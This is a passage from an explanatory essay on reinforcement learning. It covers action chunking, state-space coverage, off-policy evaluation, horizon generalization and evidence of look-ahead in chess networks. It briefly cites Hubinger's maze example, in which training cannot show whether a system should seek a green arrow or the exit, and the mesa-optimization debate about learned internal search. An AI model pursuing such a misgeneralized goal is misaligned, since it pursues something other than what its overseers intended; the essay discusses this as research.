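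Varying only the starting position is not enough to expose memorization. Machado and colleagues note that agents like the Brute still do well under these tests because everything after the start remains deterministic.

Taking the screen as input does not guarantee that an agent has learned general reactions. In a reproduction of an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, networks that map the screen to an action were trained in deterministic games and did much worse once the experimenters added mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness were more robust. The networks trained without randomness were state-conditioned, but they had probably learned good reactions only for states along a familiar route.

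### Walking with a fixed rhythm

Some tasks need little feedback. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin et al., 2023) tested a controller that moves each joint of a simulated robot back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The controller ignores the robot's state, so one could compute every target position before the episode begins. On five standard locomotion tasks, it performed about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with about 1/800 as many parameters. It did not match SAC, the strongest algorithm tested.

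The controller does use some feedback at the lowest level, where a standard motor controller measures how far each joint is from its target position and converts that distance into a torque. The body's mechanics may also absorb small errors, much as the corridor's walls absorb surplus pushes.

When the researchers added noise to one sensor or made it fail, SAC's performance dropped quickly, while the fixed rhythm was unaffected. Random pushes did hurt the fixed rhythm, which could not respond to them. SAC could learn to ignore the unreliable sensor if it trained with noise on that sensor.

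Raffin and colleagues then moved both controllers from a simulator to a real, cat-sized, four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, and the fixed rhythm's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. They attribute SAC's failure to jerky commands that worked only in simulation, so the failure may have more to do with how SAC was trained than with its use of feedback.

### Robots that commit to several actions at once

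Many robot policies that learn by copying human demonstrations use a compromise called *action chunking*. The policy looks at its camera images, predicts a short sequence of actions, or chunk, and carries out some or all of it before looking again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these blind stretches can last half a second to a second. As they get longer, the success rate usually rises, then falls. The rise is puzzling because looking more often cannot hurt the best possible policy.

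One practical reason for chunking is that large models are slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites a seven-billion-parameter model that took at least 321 milliseconds to respond, even after engineers optimized it. A robot that makes 25 moves per second needs a new action every 40 milliseconds. But slow response can't be the only reason, because chunking also helps in simulators that pause while the policy computes.

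Zeng and colleagues argue that chunking helps mainly because demonstrators rely on memory. A person who pauses before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of it. Such a policy may hover indefinitely, or keep switching between two motions and finish neither. Committing to a chunk of actions gets it past the point where the frames don't show what to do next.

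To test this, they replaced the human demonstrators with automated ones whose choices depended only on what the policy could observe. In all four simulated tasks, the best policy then took a new observation after every action. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the demonstrator for a furniture-assembly task, it became useful again to execute longer sequences of actions without new observations.

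A longer memory also removed most of the need to execute many actions without a new observation. Policies trained on 1,000 history-dependent demonstrations succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time when they saw 12 to 20 frames and took a new observation within three actions. The best two-frame policy needed to execute six actions between observations and succeeded 90.6 per cent of the time.

Derman and Strauch's theorem implies that a Markov policy, which has no memory, could match such a demonstrator's success rate. However, the policy might need the time step as an input, and it would have to continue or end each pause with exactly the right probability. The two-frame policies did not receive the time step and had to learn those probabilities from demonstrations.

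Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that the benefit of chunking often doesn't come from committing to a sequence of actions. They made chunking policies choose each action separately, but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, these delayed policies matched or beat ordinary chunking on average. In cases where a fixed delay was not enough to match chunking, randomly varying the delay worked. They compare chunking's benefit to that of combining several models, because a chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of different ages.

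Imitation errors can also compound. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough action chunks prevent exponential error growth if the physical system is stable without feedback. However, replanning from a new observation does not guarantee a correction. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly altered one action in simulated manipulation tasks and compared the robot's path with an undisturbed one. The gap between the paths rarely showed a clear tendency to shrink, whether the robot finished its chunk or replanned at every step, although many measurements were inconclusive.

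None of this contradicts the result that the best closed-loop policy is at least as good as any fixed plan. The policies in these experiments had limited inputs and imperfect training, and acting for stretches without feedback compensated for some of their weaknesses.

Chunks can also speed up reinforcement learning, because a learner that evaluates several actions at once can pass information about rewards back through fewer steps. But recorded sequences may look more reliable than they are. For example, an episode from the corridor contains extra pushes exactly where moves happened to fail. Another robot that replays those pushes blind gets the same benefit only if its own moves fail in suitable places.

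Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, measure this mismatch. Suppose an optimal policy generated the data, and an agent replays its chunks of h actions blind, choosing them as often as they occur in the data. Let ε be a bound on how much the replay changes the probability of any event concerning the state and action at a given step of the chunk, or the state at its end. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best chunked policy then falls short of the best closed-loop policy by at most

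γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γ^h))

and no smaller bound holds in general. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.01 and each chunk has five actions, the loss can be about 17, out of a maximum total reward of 100. Their algorithm evaluates long chunks to learn faster, but trains the policy to output shorter ones so that it can react.

Acting without new observations does the most harm when objects move. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. When the arm carried out ten actions and then stopped to compute the next chunk of actions, it succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, because the cube kept moving while the arm waited. Methods that computed the next chunk while the arm was still moving succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. The new chunk also had to join the old one smoothly, or the arm would jump.

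Replanning more often didn't always help. One policy barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, the observation had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start and never got past it. Most settings in these experiments had 15 to 20 trials, so only the larger differences mean much.

The best length for a blind stretch may vary within a task. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) lengthens the stretch while the arm moves freely and shortens it for grasping and placing. Li and colleagues instead replanned when the policy was uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed length. Uncertainty was a poor signal because a policy can be confident even when the object is about to move away.

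### When feedback can correct an error

Feedback works so well in the corridor because the robot observes its cell accurately, has more moves than it needs, and can recover from a failure by trying again.

Occasional misreadings do little harm. If one reading in ten made the robot push into a wall, it would still arrive within 70 moves about 98 per cent of the time. But if the sensor got stuck on the first cell, the policy would keep pushing in the first direction and never arrive. The blind plan with seven pushes per stretch would still work 77 per cent of the time.

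Spare moves help only if the robot can respond to what it sees in time, which is harder when observations are old or actions take effect late.

If a failed move dropped the robot into a pit instead of leaving it in place, no number of extra moves would raise its chance of arriving above 0.5 per cent. Feedback can help with an irreversible error only by preventing it. In Q*bert, an agent that jumps off the edge of the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing before it lands on the edge, and the previous action will probably stop repeating before it carries the agent off.

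UMBC's grid has a cell of sand that the robot can never leave, and each move has a one-in-ten chance of slipping to either side. If the robot is next to the sand and tries to go straight up past it, it may slip in. It can avoid this by pushing into the wall on the opposite side until a slip carries it up or down, though this takes several moves. The policy has to be learned before the robot reaches the sand, because the robot can't get out and try again.

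## What it takes to cover the state space

The corridor policy could recover from any failed move because it had a correct entry for every cell. Training does not always supply correct entries for every state. The entries it supplies depend on *state-space coverage*, which is how well the training data represent the states, and the actions in them, that matter when the policy is in use.

### A ratio that measures coverage

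Suppose half the journeys in a delivery firm's records went from A through M to B, and the other half from C through M to D. The firm wants a policy for going from A through M to D. No driver has made that journey, but drivers have made both decisions it requires, to go from A to M and from M to D.

Let d^π(s, a) be the share of a policy's decisions in which it is in state s and takes action a. This is the policy's occupancy, divided by its total so that the shares add up to 1. Let d^D(s, a) be the same share in the training data. The coverage ratio of the policy is

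C^π = max_{s, a} d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the pairs that the policy uses. Each of the new policy's two decisions makes up half of its total and a quarter of the firm's records, so the ratio is 2. The same comparison for whole journeys gives infinity, because the records contain no journey from A to D.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this ratio "single policy concentrability". It is never below 1, since both sets of shares add up to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a value close to 1 means the data resemble what the policy would produce. A stricter version takes the maximum over all policies, so the data must cover everything any policy might do. The reply to the novelty argument requires only the single-policy version.

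The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the ratio. If only one journey in 1,000 had gone from M to D, the ratio would be 1,000, and the firm would need about 1,000 times as many records to see that road as often as the new policy would use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound of order |S|H²C/ε² on the number of samples that suffice to learn a policy within ε of the optimum, where |S| is the number of states and C is the ratio for the optimal policy. The power of H varies with the details of the problem, but the bound does not contain |A|^H.

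If no driver ever went from M to D, the ratio is infinite. The records would look the same whether that road was open or closed, so the firm could not use them to find out which. According to the economics survey, no algorithm can then guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the data. This is a worst case, and a learner can still pick the best of the policies that the data do cover, which may beat the drivers' habits. The maximum is also a severe measure, because it is infinite even if a policy takes an unrecorded road only once in 10,000 journeys. If each journey is worth between 0 and 1, the gap in the records can then lower the policy's average value by at most 0.0001 per journey.

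The ratio for the optimal policy is also hard to check, because it depends on the policy the learner is trying to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one cannot compute it exactly from data and has to rely on approximate diagnostics.

### Judging one policy from another's data

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how much reward one policy would earn, using data from a different policy. A hospital might use it to assess a new treatment rule from old records, since trying the rule on patients could be risky. Here we can calculate exactly how much worse it is to count sequences instead of states.

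The standard method, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded episode by how much likelier it is under the new policy than under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, which leaves a product with one factor per step:

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Suppose there are two actions, the old policy chose between them at random, and the new policy always takes the same action in a given state. Each factor is 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice, and 0 otherwise. An episode of H steps therefore has weight 2^H if every action matches, which happens with probability 2^−H, and weight 0 if any action differs. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is 2^(2H) × 2^−H = 2^H. At H = 50 this is about 10^15. The estimate would almost always be zero, because a full match occurs on average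 only once in about 10^15 episodes.

The novelty argument holds for this method, because the method treats each action sequence as a separate case. It therefore learns nothing from an episode whose actions differ from the new policy's at even one step.

Each step can instead be weighted by d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a), the pair's share of the policy's decisions divided by its share of the data. Suppose ten states form a ring, the two actions move the agent clockwise or anticlockwise, and every episode starts in a random state. Random actions then visit all 20 state–action pairs equally often, so each pair makes up a twentieth of the data. A pair's share of the policy's decisions is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 20 for every policy and every horizon. For the policy "always go clockwise", the ratio is 2 for clockwise moves and 0 for anticlockwise ones, so the estimate is the average reward of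 the recorded clockwise moves, which are half of the data.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, use a similar ring to show that the problem remains when the two policies are less different. The old policy goes clockwise with probability ρ, and the new one goes anticlockwise with probability ρ. Both visit all the states equally often in the long run, so the weight of a step depends only on its action. The average squared weight of an H-step episode, however, is A^H, where

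A = (ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³) / (ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.6, A is 7/6. The table compares the average squared weights in this case with those for random data and the policy "always go clockwise".

| Steps | Random data, whole episodes | Random data, single steps | ρ = 0.6, whole episodes | ρ = 0.6, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 4.7 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 2 | 22 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 | 2,200 | 1.17 |
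| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2 | 5.0 million | 1.17 |

State weights are hard to compute directly because they depend on how often the new policy would visit each state, which depends on transition probabilities that are usually unknown. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the weights using a consistency condition. If the weights are right, the weighted flow of moves into each state, adjusted for the new policy's choice of actions, must equal the weighted number of visits to that state. Their algorithm adjusts the weights until the largest violation measured by any of its test functions is very small.

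The method was tested on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states. It estimated the new policy's average reward almost as accurately as data from that policy itself would have allowed. With discounted rewards, its estimates improved as the recorded episodes got longer, while those from methods that multiply ratios got worse. The old and new policies came from late stages of the same training run, so coverage was probably good.

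### What state weighting cannot promise

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that the state weight for a given state, action and time equals the average of the trajectory weights over all the recorded routes that lead there. The saving comes from this merging of routes, which also makes dynamic programming efficient. It disappears if the agent uses its whole history as its state, because only one route then leads to each state.

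They also showed that state weighting does not guarantee lower variance, even when the weights are exact. In one of their two-step examples, the variance was 0.23 with trajectory weights and 0.32 with state weights. Averaging makes the estimate for each step less variable, but the total is a sum over steps, and errors at different steps that cancelled before averaging may no longer cancel.

As an extreme example, suppose an agent makes two decisions and receives a reward of 1 after the first and -1 after the second, whatever it does. Every episode's rewards total 0, so trajectory weighting always gives 0. With random data and a deterministic new policy, state weighting multiplies each reward by its own weight of 2 or 0. The weighted rewards cancel only half the time, and the variance of the estimate is 2.

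Over long horizons, state weighting has lower variance than trajectory weighting under fairly mild conditions. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance of trajectory weighting eventually grows exponentially with the horizon H, while that of state weighting grows no faster than H² if the ratios stay bounded. The variance of state weighting does grow that fast in their example, where the first action sends the agent into one of two chains that never meet, and only one chain gives a reward of 1 at every step. A single episode yields an estimate of either 0 or 2H, with a variance of H².

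### The combination lock

The bounded ratio is an assumption about the data that can fail in a long task. Suppose a lock has 20 positions, and at each one, one of four actions moves the agent forward while the other three send it back to the start. The lock has 80 state–action pairs, and the correct policy is a table with 20 entries. But an agent that acts at random gets through all 20 positions with probability 4^−20 per attempt, so it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

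The coverage ratio shows the same problem. In a task with 20 states, the correct policy makes a twentieth of its decisions at the last position. In data from random actions, the correct move at that position makes up about 0.75 × 4^−20 of all decisions. The ratio is about 4^20/15, or 73 billion.

Coverage is still all that matters, but in this case it gets exponentially worse as the task gets longer. Conditioning on state removes |A|^H from the number of reactions a policy has to store, but a careless learner may still take time that grows with |A|^H to find them.

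A systematic learner avoids the problem. After each reset, it repeats the actions it has found to be correct and tries a new one at the first unsolved position. It can fail at most three times per position. A failure at position k takes k moves, so the failures take at most 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 630 moves in total, and the successful attempt takes another 20. The learner needs to keep a record of what it has tried, but the finished policy is still a table that doesn't depend on the past.

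Whether a learner can do this depends on how it gets its data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three settings. With a simulator that can start from any state, the learner can sample any pair, and 80 samples would reveal everything about the lock. In *online* learning, the agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. In *offline* learning, it has a fixed set of records and cannot add to their coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes how exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for informative visits, can steer online agents towards poorly covered states.

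The lock is an unusually harsh task because it gives no sign of progress before the end and one mistake undoes all earlier progress. In the corridor, a failed move sets the agent back by only one move, so random data would cover the far end much better than it does in the lock.

### Errors that build up along the horizon

Length can make learning difficult even when coverage is complete. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks offline on locks with two actions per position and between 256 and 4,096 positions, using data that covered each lock uniformly. They compared two versions of DQN. One updated its estimate for a state from its estimate for the next state. The other used the rewards of the next 64 steps and its estimate for the state reached after them.

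As the lock got longer, the one-step version deteriorated faster. Its value estimates were much less accurate, and within an episode the errors grew with distance from the end. One-step learning passes information back through a long chain of estimates, each of which can add an error. If every link adds 0.01 in the same direction, a state 512 steps from the end is off by about 5. With 64-step updates, the same distance takes eight links. Enlarging the network or lowering the learning rate helped little or not at all.

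Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on one that involved rearranging eight cubes. Poor coverage is unlikely to explain the failures, because the same kind of data was good enough for versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

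Multi-step updates helped on many of the tasks, as did two-level policies, in which one part picks a nearby subgoal and the other moves towards it. The researchers suggest that two-level policies are easier to learn because the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment. Only their method, SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, made real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master them all.

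SHARSA generates several candidate subgoals as it runs and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. This is a small search that engineers built in, rather than one that emerged from training. SHARSA's success is weak evidence that comparing plans is useful on long tasks, because multi-step updates also helped and they change only the training.

Cheikhi and Russo found that, with a fixed policy and values stored in a table, the error of temporal difference learning in comparing two states need not grow with the horizon. The results above involve neural networks, in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. This may be why errors accumulate there.

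Shortening the horizon also has risks. Multi-step updates assume that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to optimal, so a later mistake in a stretch can make a good first action look bad. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways a shorter horizon can discard information needed to find the optimal policy.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

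Some policies trained only on short tasks also succeed at longer ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in policies that receive a goal g along with the state s. For such a policy, coverage is measured over pairs of states and goals. A building with 10,000 locations has 100 million pairs, and short training episodes cover only those in which the state and goal are close together. The ratio for distant pairs is infinite, so any success with them has to come from generalization.

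A policy has *horizon generalization* if being optimal for all nearby state-goal pairs makes it optimal for all pairs. A related property is *planning invariance*, which means that the policy takes the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a suitable waypoint on the way there. For example, a driver going from Lyon to Paris leaves Lyon by the same road as a driver going only to a town along the route. Adding a planner to a planning-invariant policy does not help, because the policy already acts as if it had the waypoints.

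Their theorem concerns policies that always take the action that most reduces a distance d(s, g) to the goal. The distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w, but it may differ between the two directions, as it does with one-way streets. The theorem states that if such a policy is optimal for every pair less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for every pair. In its simplest form, it assumes a deterministic world with no states outside the set that training covered.

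The proof works by doubling:

1. The policy is optimal for all goals within distance c, from every starting state.
2. Take a goal between c and 2c away. Some waypoint on the best route lies within c of the current state, so the policy knows the best action for reaching the waypoint.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes that same action when heading for the goal. It is therefore optimal up to distance 2c.
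4. The same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on. If c is 10 steps, six doublings reach 640.

Step 2 needs distances that add up exactly along the best route, as true shortest distances do. The triangle inequality only sets an upper limit on a long distance, so a trained network could satisfy it and still underestimate how far away some goals are. Without planning invariance there is no guarantee, and Myers and colleagues construct policies that are optimal up to a horizon H and wrong at H + 1.

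Real policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. The researchers define η as the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, some networks that measured ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5. A network built to satisfy the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8. If η stays constant, goals eight times as far away keep 12.5 per cent of the original success rate in the first case and 51 per cent in the second.

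They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Several methods generalized to some extent, but none perfectly, and both the learning algorithm and the form of the distance function affected how well they generalized. In a larger maze and with a simulated humanoid, a network that satisfied the triangle inequality again generalized better than a standard one.

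Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, combined a distance of this kind with multi-step updates. Their method outperformed earlier offline methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, including mazes that required much longer routes than any in the training data. They also proved that, in the tabular setting, the learned policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data, provided the data include every action in every state.

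This shows that success on long, unfamiliar tasks doesn't imply internal search. A policy trained only on short journeys can make long ones by repeatedly choosing the action with the smallest estimated distance to the goal, without simulating the journey. In the tabular version of the experiment, the researchers did the planning beforehand by repeatedly replacing each d(s, g) with the smallest value of d(s, w) + d(w, g) over all waypoints w. The resulting policy generalized almost perfectly. A neural network might still do something similar internally when it receives a goal. The theorem also assumes that training visited every state, so it doesn't cover what happens in unvisited ones.

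### Too many states to visit

Most interesting tasks have far more states than any training run can visit. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Each state combines one of five locations, one of five degrees of tidiness, and four yes/no features, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee, which makes 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states. Adding k more yes/no features multiplies the number by 2^k, as in Ginsberg's count of sensor readings.

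If we also record whether each of 30 office lights is on, there are about 430 billion states, and a billion recorded transitions could start from at most one in 430 of them. Nearly every state the robot meets could be new. Yet if the lights affect neither the robot's actions nor its rewards, a policy with 400 entries is still optimal, because it can treat states that differ only in their lights alike, just as it treats different routes to the same state alike.

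A learner benefits from this only if it generalizes across combinations instead of treating each one separately. To generalize, it has to find out which features matter and how. Boutilier and colleagues note that analysts in operations research often do this by hand, leaving out features they consider irrelevant, whereas AI researchers usually want the system to solve the problem without such expertise.

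Generalization can also work when every feature matters. Suppose the advantage of going left over going right is a fixed amount plus a separate contribution from each of 40 yes/no features. There are about 1.1 trillion states but only 41 unknown numbers, and measuring the advantage in 41 suitably chosen states is enough to determine them. This works because the contributions add. If the features could combine in any way, knowing the answer in one state would not help predict the answer in another. Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, proved that some problems with short descriptions have no compact optimal policy of any kind that is quick to evaluate, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

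Where generalization is possible, the features must vary separately across the visited states for the data to determine the 41 numbers. If two features always had the same value in training, the data fix only the sum of their contributions, and the learner has to divide that sum between them some other way. Any division fits the training data equally well, but the resulting policies can behave differently in states where the two features have different values.

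In Hubinger's mazes with the green arrow, the system never encountered a state in training where the arrow and the exit were in different places. More data from the same mazes therefore could not show which of the two it was meant to seek.

The theory does not predict how well a trained network will generalize to states it has never visited, so researchers have to measure this, for instance by testing the network on chess positions that did not occur in training.

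## New states, and search inside a state-conditioned policy

Chess players meet unfamiliar positions in almost every game. The novelty argument is harder to answer when it concerns new states like these instead of new action sequences:

1. A task can have far more states than any training run visits.
2. Most of the states that a policy meets in use are therefore new.
3. Stored reactions serve only the states that training visited.
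4. Therefore a policy that acts well in new states must search internally.

Storing reactions by state is not enough here, just as it was not enough for the unfamiliar wall layouts in the robot's grid. The weak point is premise 3, which is true of a table but not of a policy that generalizes. In the example with 40 yes/no features, the policy chose the right action in a new state using only addition.

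A state-conditioned policy may also search, however. Suppose V(s) estimates how good a chess position s is for White, and T(s, a) is the position after move a. White could choose a move by the rule

π(s) = argmax_a min_b V(T(T(s, a), b))

The rule tries every move a, assumes that Black answers with the reply b that is worst for White, and picks the move that leaves White best off. This is a search two moves deep, one by each player. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, it evaluates about 900 positions to choose one move. But the rule's only input is s, so it is a stationary state-conditioned policy. A network trained to imitate π might do the same calculation internally or predict the result from features of s.

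A network uses patterns if it scores a move from features of the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. It looks ahead if it works out later moves and these affect its current choice. Search also requires comparison. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* defines it as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, so a program that follows a single line of play looks ahead without searching.

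### A disagreement about chess

In 2019 the best programs for chess and Go combined a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly explores promising continuations and usually plays the move it has explored most. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that tuned reactions alone do not scale to such games, for the same reason that underlies their model of N task instances. If someone managed to train a plain DQN network to play chess well, they thought, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A footnote restricted this claim to networks with reasonable computational limits, since an unlimited one could store the best move for every position.

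A commenter on the post disagreed, expecting a very large bundle of heuristics to play chess well given enough capacity and training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, might already do so with its tree search switched off. The commenter also doubted that learned search would generalize as easily as the post assumed. Search works only if the system can identify its options, predict their results and evaluate those results. AlphaZero's programmers gave its search the rules of the game, whereas a search that emerged inside a network would need to learn them.

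One of the post's authors replied that AlphaZero without its search was probably about as strong as an International Master, well short of superhuman. The author suspected that AlphaZero's network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The commenter expected the opposite trend, and thought that even if a network did something like tree search, a larger one trained the same way might stop doing it. After another participant proposed the SHA-256 game, the commenter limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but had no definition of them.

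Both sides therefore accepted that a network might play strong chess without an external search program. Playing strength shows how well a policy can do in new positions, but it is not enough on its own to settle their disagreement.

### Strong play in unfamiliar positions

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search, spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken about 8,900 days without parallel computing. They then trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations, the largest with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Their program uses the network to estimate the value of every legal move, then plays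 the move with the highest value.

In 1,000 games from a later month, only 14.7 per cent of the positions had occurred in training, and most of those were from the opening. For a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the share was 1.33 per cent. Most positions were therefore new, so the second premise of the novelty argument holds for chess. The network still found every move of the solution in 95.4 per cent of the puzzles.

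In fast games on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Elo ratings are relative to a pool of players, so ratings from different pools are hard to compare. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that humans resign in lost positions where programs would play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Stockfish, with the same thinking time it had used to label the data, reached an Elo rating of 2713 against other programs. The standard Elo formula predicts that a player rated 414 points lower will score about 8 per cent of the points against it. Puzzle accuracy rose with network size, from 88.9 per cent at 9 million parameters to 95.4 per cent at 270 million, but it is unclear whether size alone would close the rating gap.

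Their tournament also bears on the 2019 disagreement. AlphaZero's policy network alone had a rating of 1777, compared with 2470 for the version with tree search. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, the figures were 2292 and 2858, so external search still added hundreds of points. But better networks had replaced much of what search used to add. Leela's value network reached 2418, close to AlphaZero with its full search, by comparing only the positions one move ahead.

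Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a large network can approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their results rule out memorization of whole positions, but a network can approximate the results of a search without searching. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because a network might perform successive steps of a search in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. Layers that carried out a search would produce a gain from depth, but deeper networks can also recognize more complicated patterns.

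The program still does some comparison, since it is built to score each legal move and play the best. A smaller network trained to output a move directly solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, against 83.3 per cent with move scoring. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the amount of training data, because each position provides one best move but about 30 move values.

### Puzzles and whole games

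The strongest networks of this kind now come from Leela. Leela's policy network gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, instead of scoring moves one at a time. It learns to match how often a tree search explored each move. Planning therefore shaped the policy during training, even if no search runs when it plays.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve a recent Leela network by having it play against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, the best versions solved 94.9 per cent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 per cent. The largest gain in playing strength was about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 8. Some of that gain may be luck, because it was the best result from many configurations. The researchers avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" level, because the ratings come from fast online games and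 matches between programs.

For comparison, they trained the same network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions. It then solved 96.8 per cent of puzzles outside its training set, by far the best result in their study. But its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network.

They attribute the collapse to training on a fixed collection of positions rather than on the network's own games. Puzzles are built to contain a winning move, so they don't cover most positions in a game, which have none. A policy can therefore generalize well to new puzzles while getting worse at the states it visits in play. But the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the puzzle-trained network also learned from given answers instead of by reinforcement learning.

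Self-play mostly promoted moves that the original network already ranked near the top. When the original network chose the wrong move, it ranked the correct one second 71 per cent of the time. Neither of the two versions that Miłosz and colleagues examined learned to play the correct move in the 390 positions where the original network had given it a probability below 5 per cent.

The original network's accuracy also depended on how far away checkmate was:

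| Forced mate in | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

These are full moves, so a mate in five allows the opponent four replies. An exhaustive search to that depth would find all these mates. The decline suggests that the network either looks ahead imperfectly or uses patterns that become less reliable in longer combinations.

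### Later moves inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the internal workings of an earlier Leela network. They adapted it to receive only the current position, so it was state-conditioned. The network is a 15-layer transformer that has a separate set of numbers, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine which squares matter at each stage of the calculation.

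In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, it should hold important information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board that changed the network's choice of move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then reran the original position, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move falls, those activations carried information that the network needed.

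On average, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 at layer 10, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from patching any other square averaged only 0.55, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, which obviously matter.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, each with a weight for every pair of squares. In one head in the twelfth layer, they set to zero the single weight that carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other weights had a much smaller effect.

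Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's destination square, except back to its starting square. The network could still represent the move but was less able to use its consequences. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested.

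Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information from activations. It predicted the destination of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights. The activations therefore contain information about the third move, and the interventions show that the network uses it.

This is good evidence of look-ahead. A learned pattern for knight sacrifices might also involve the rook's destination, but it is harder to explain with such a pattern why blocking the consequences of the rook move does so much damage. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so their result does not establish search. They also chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, which makes look-ahead more likely than in ordinary positions. They could not explain why the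 opponent's reply, the second move, seemed to matter much less.

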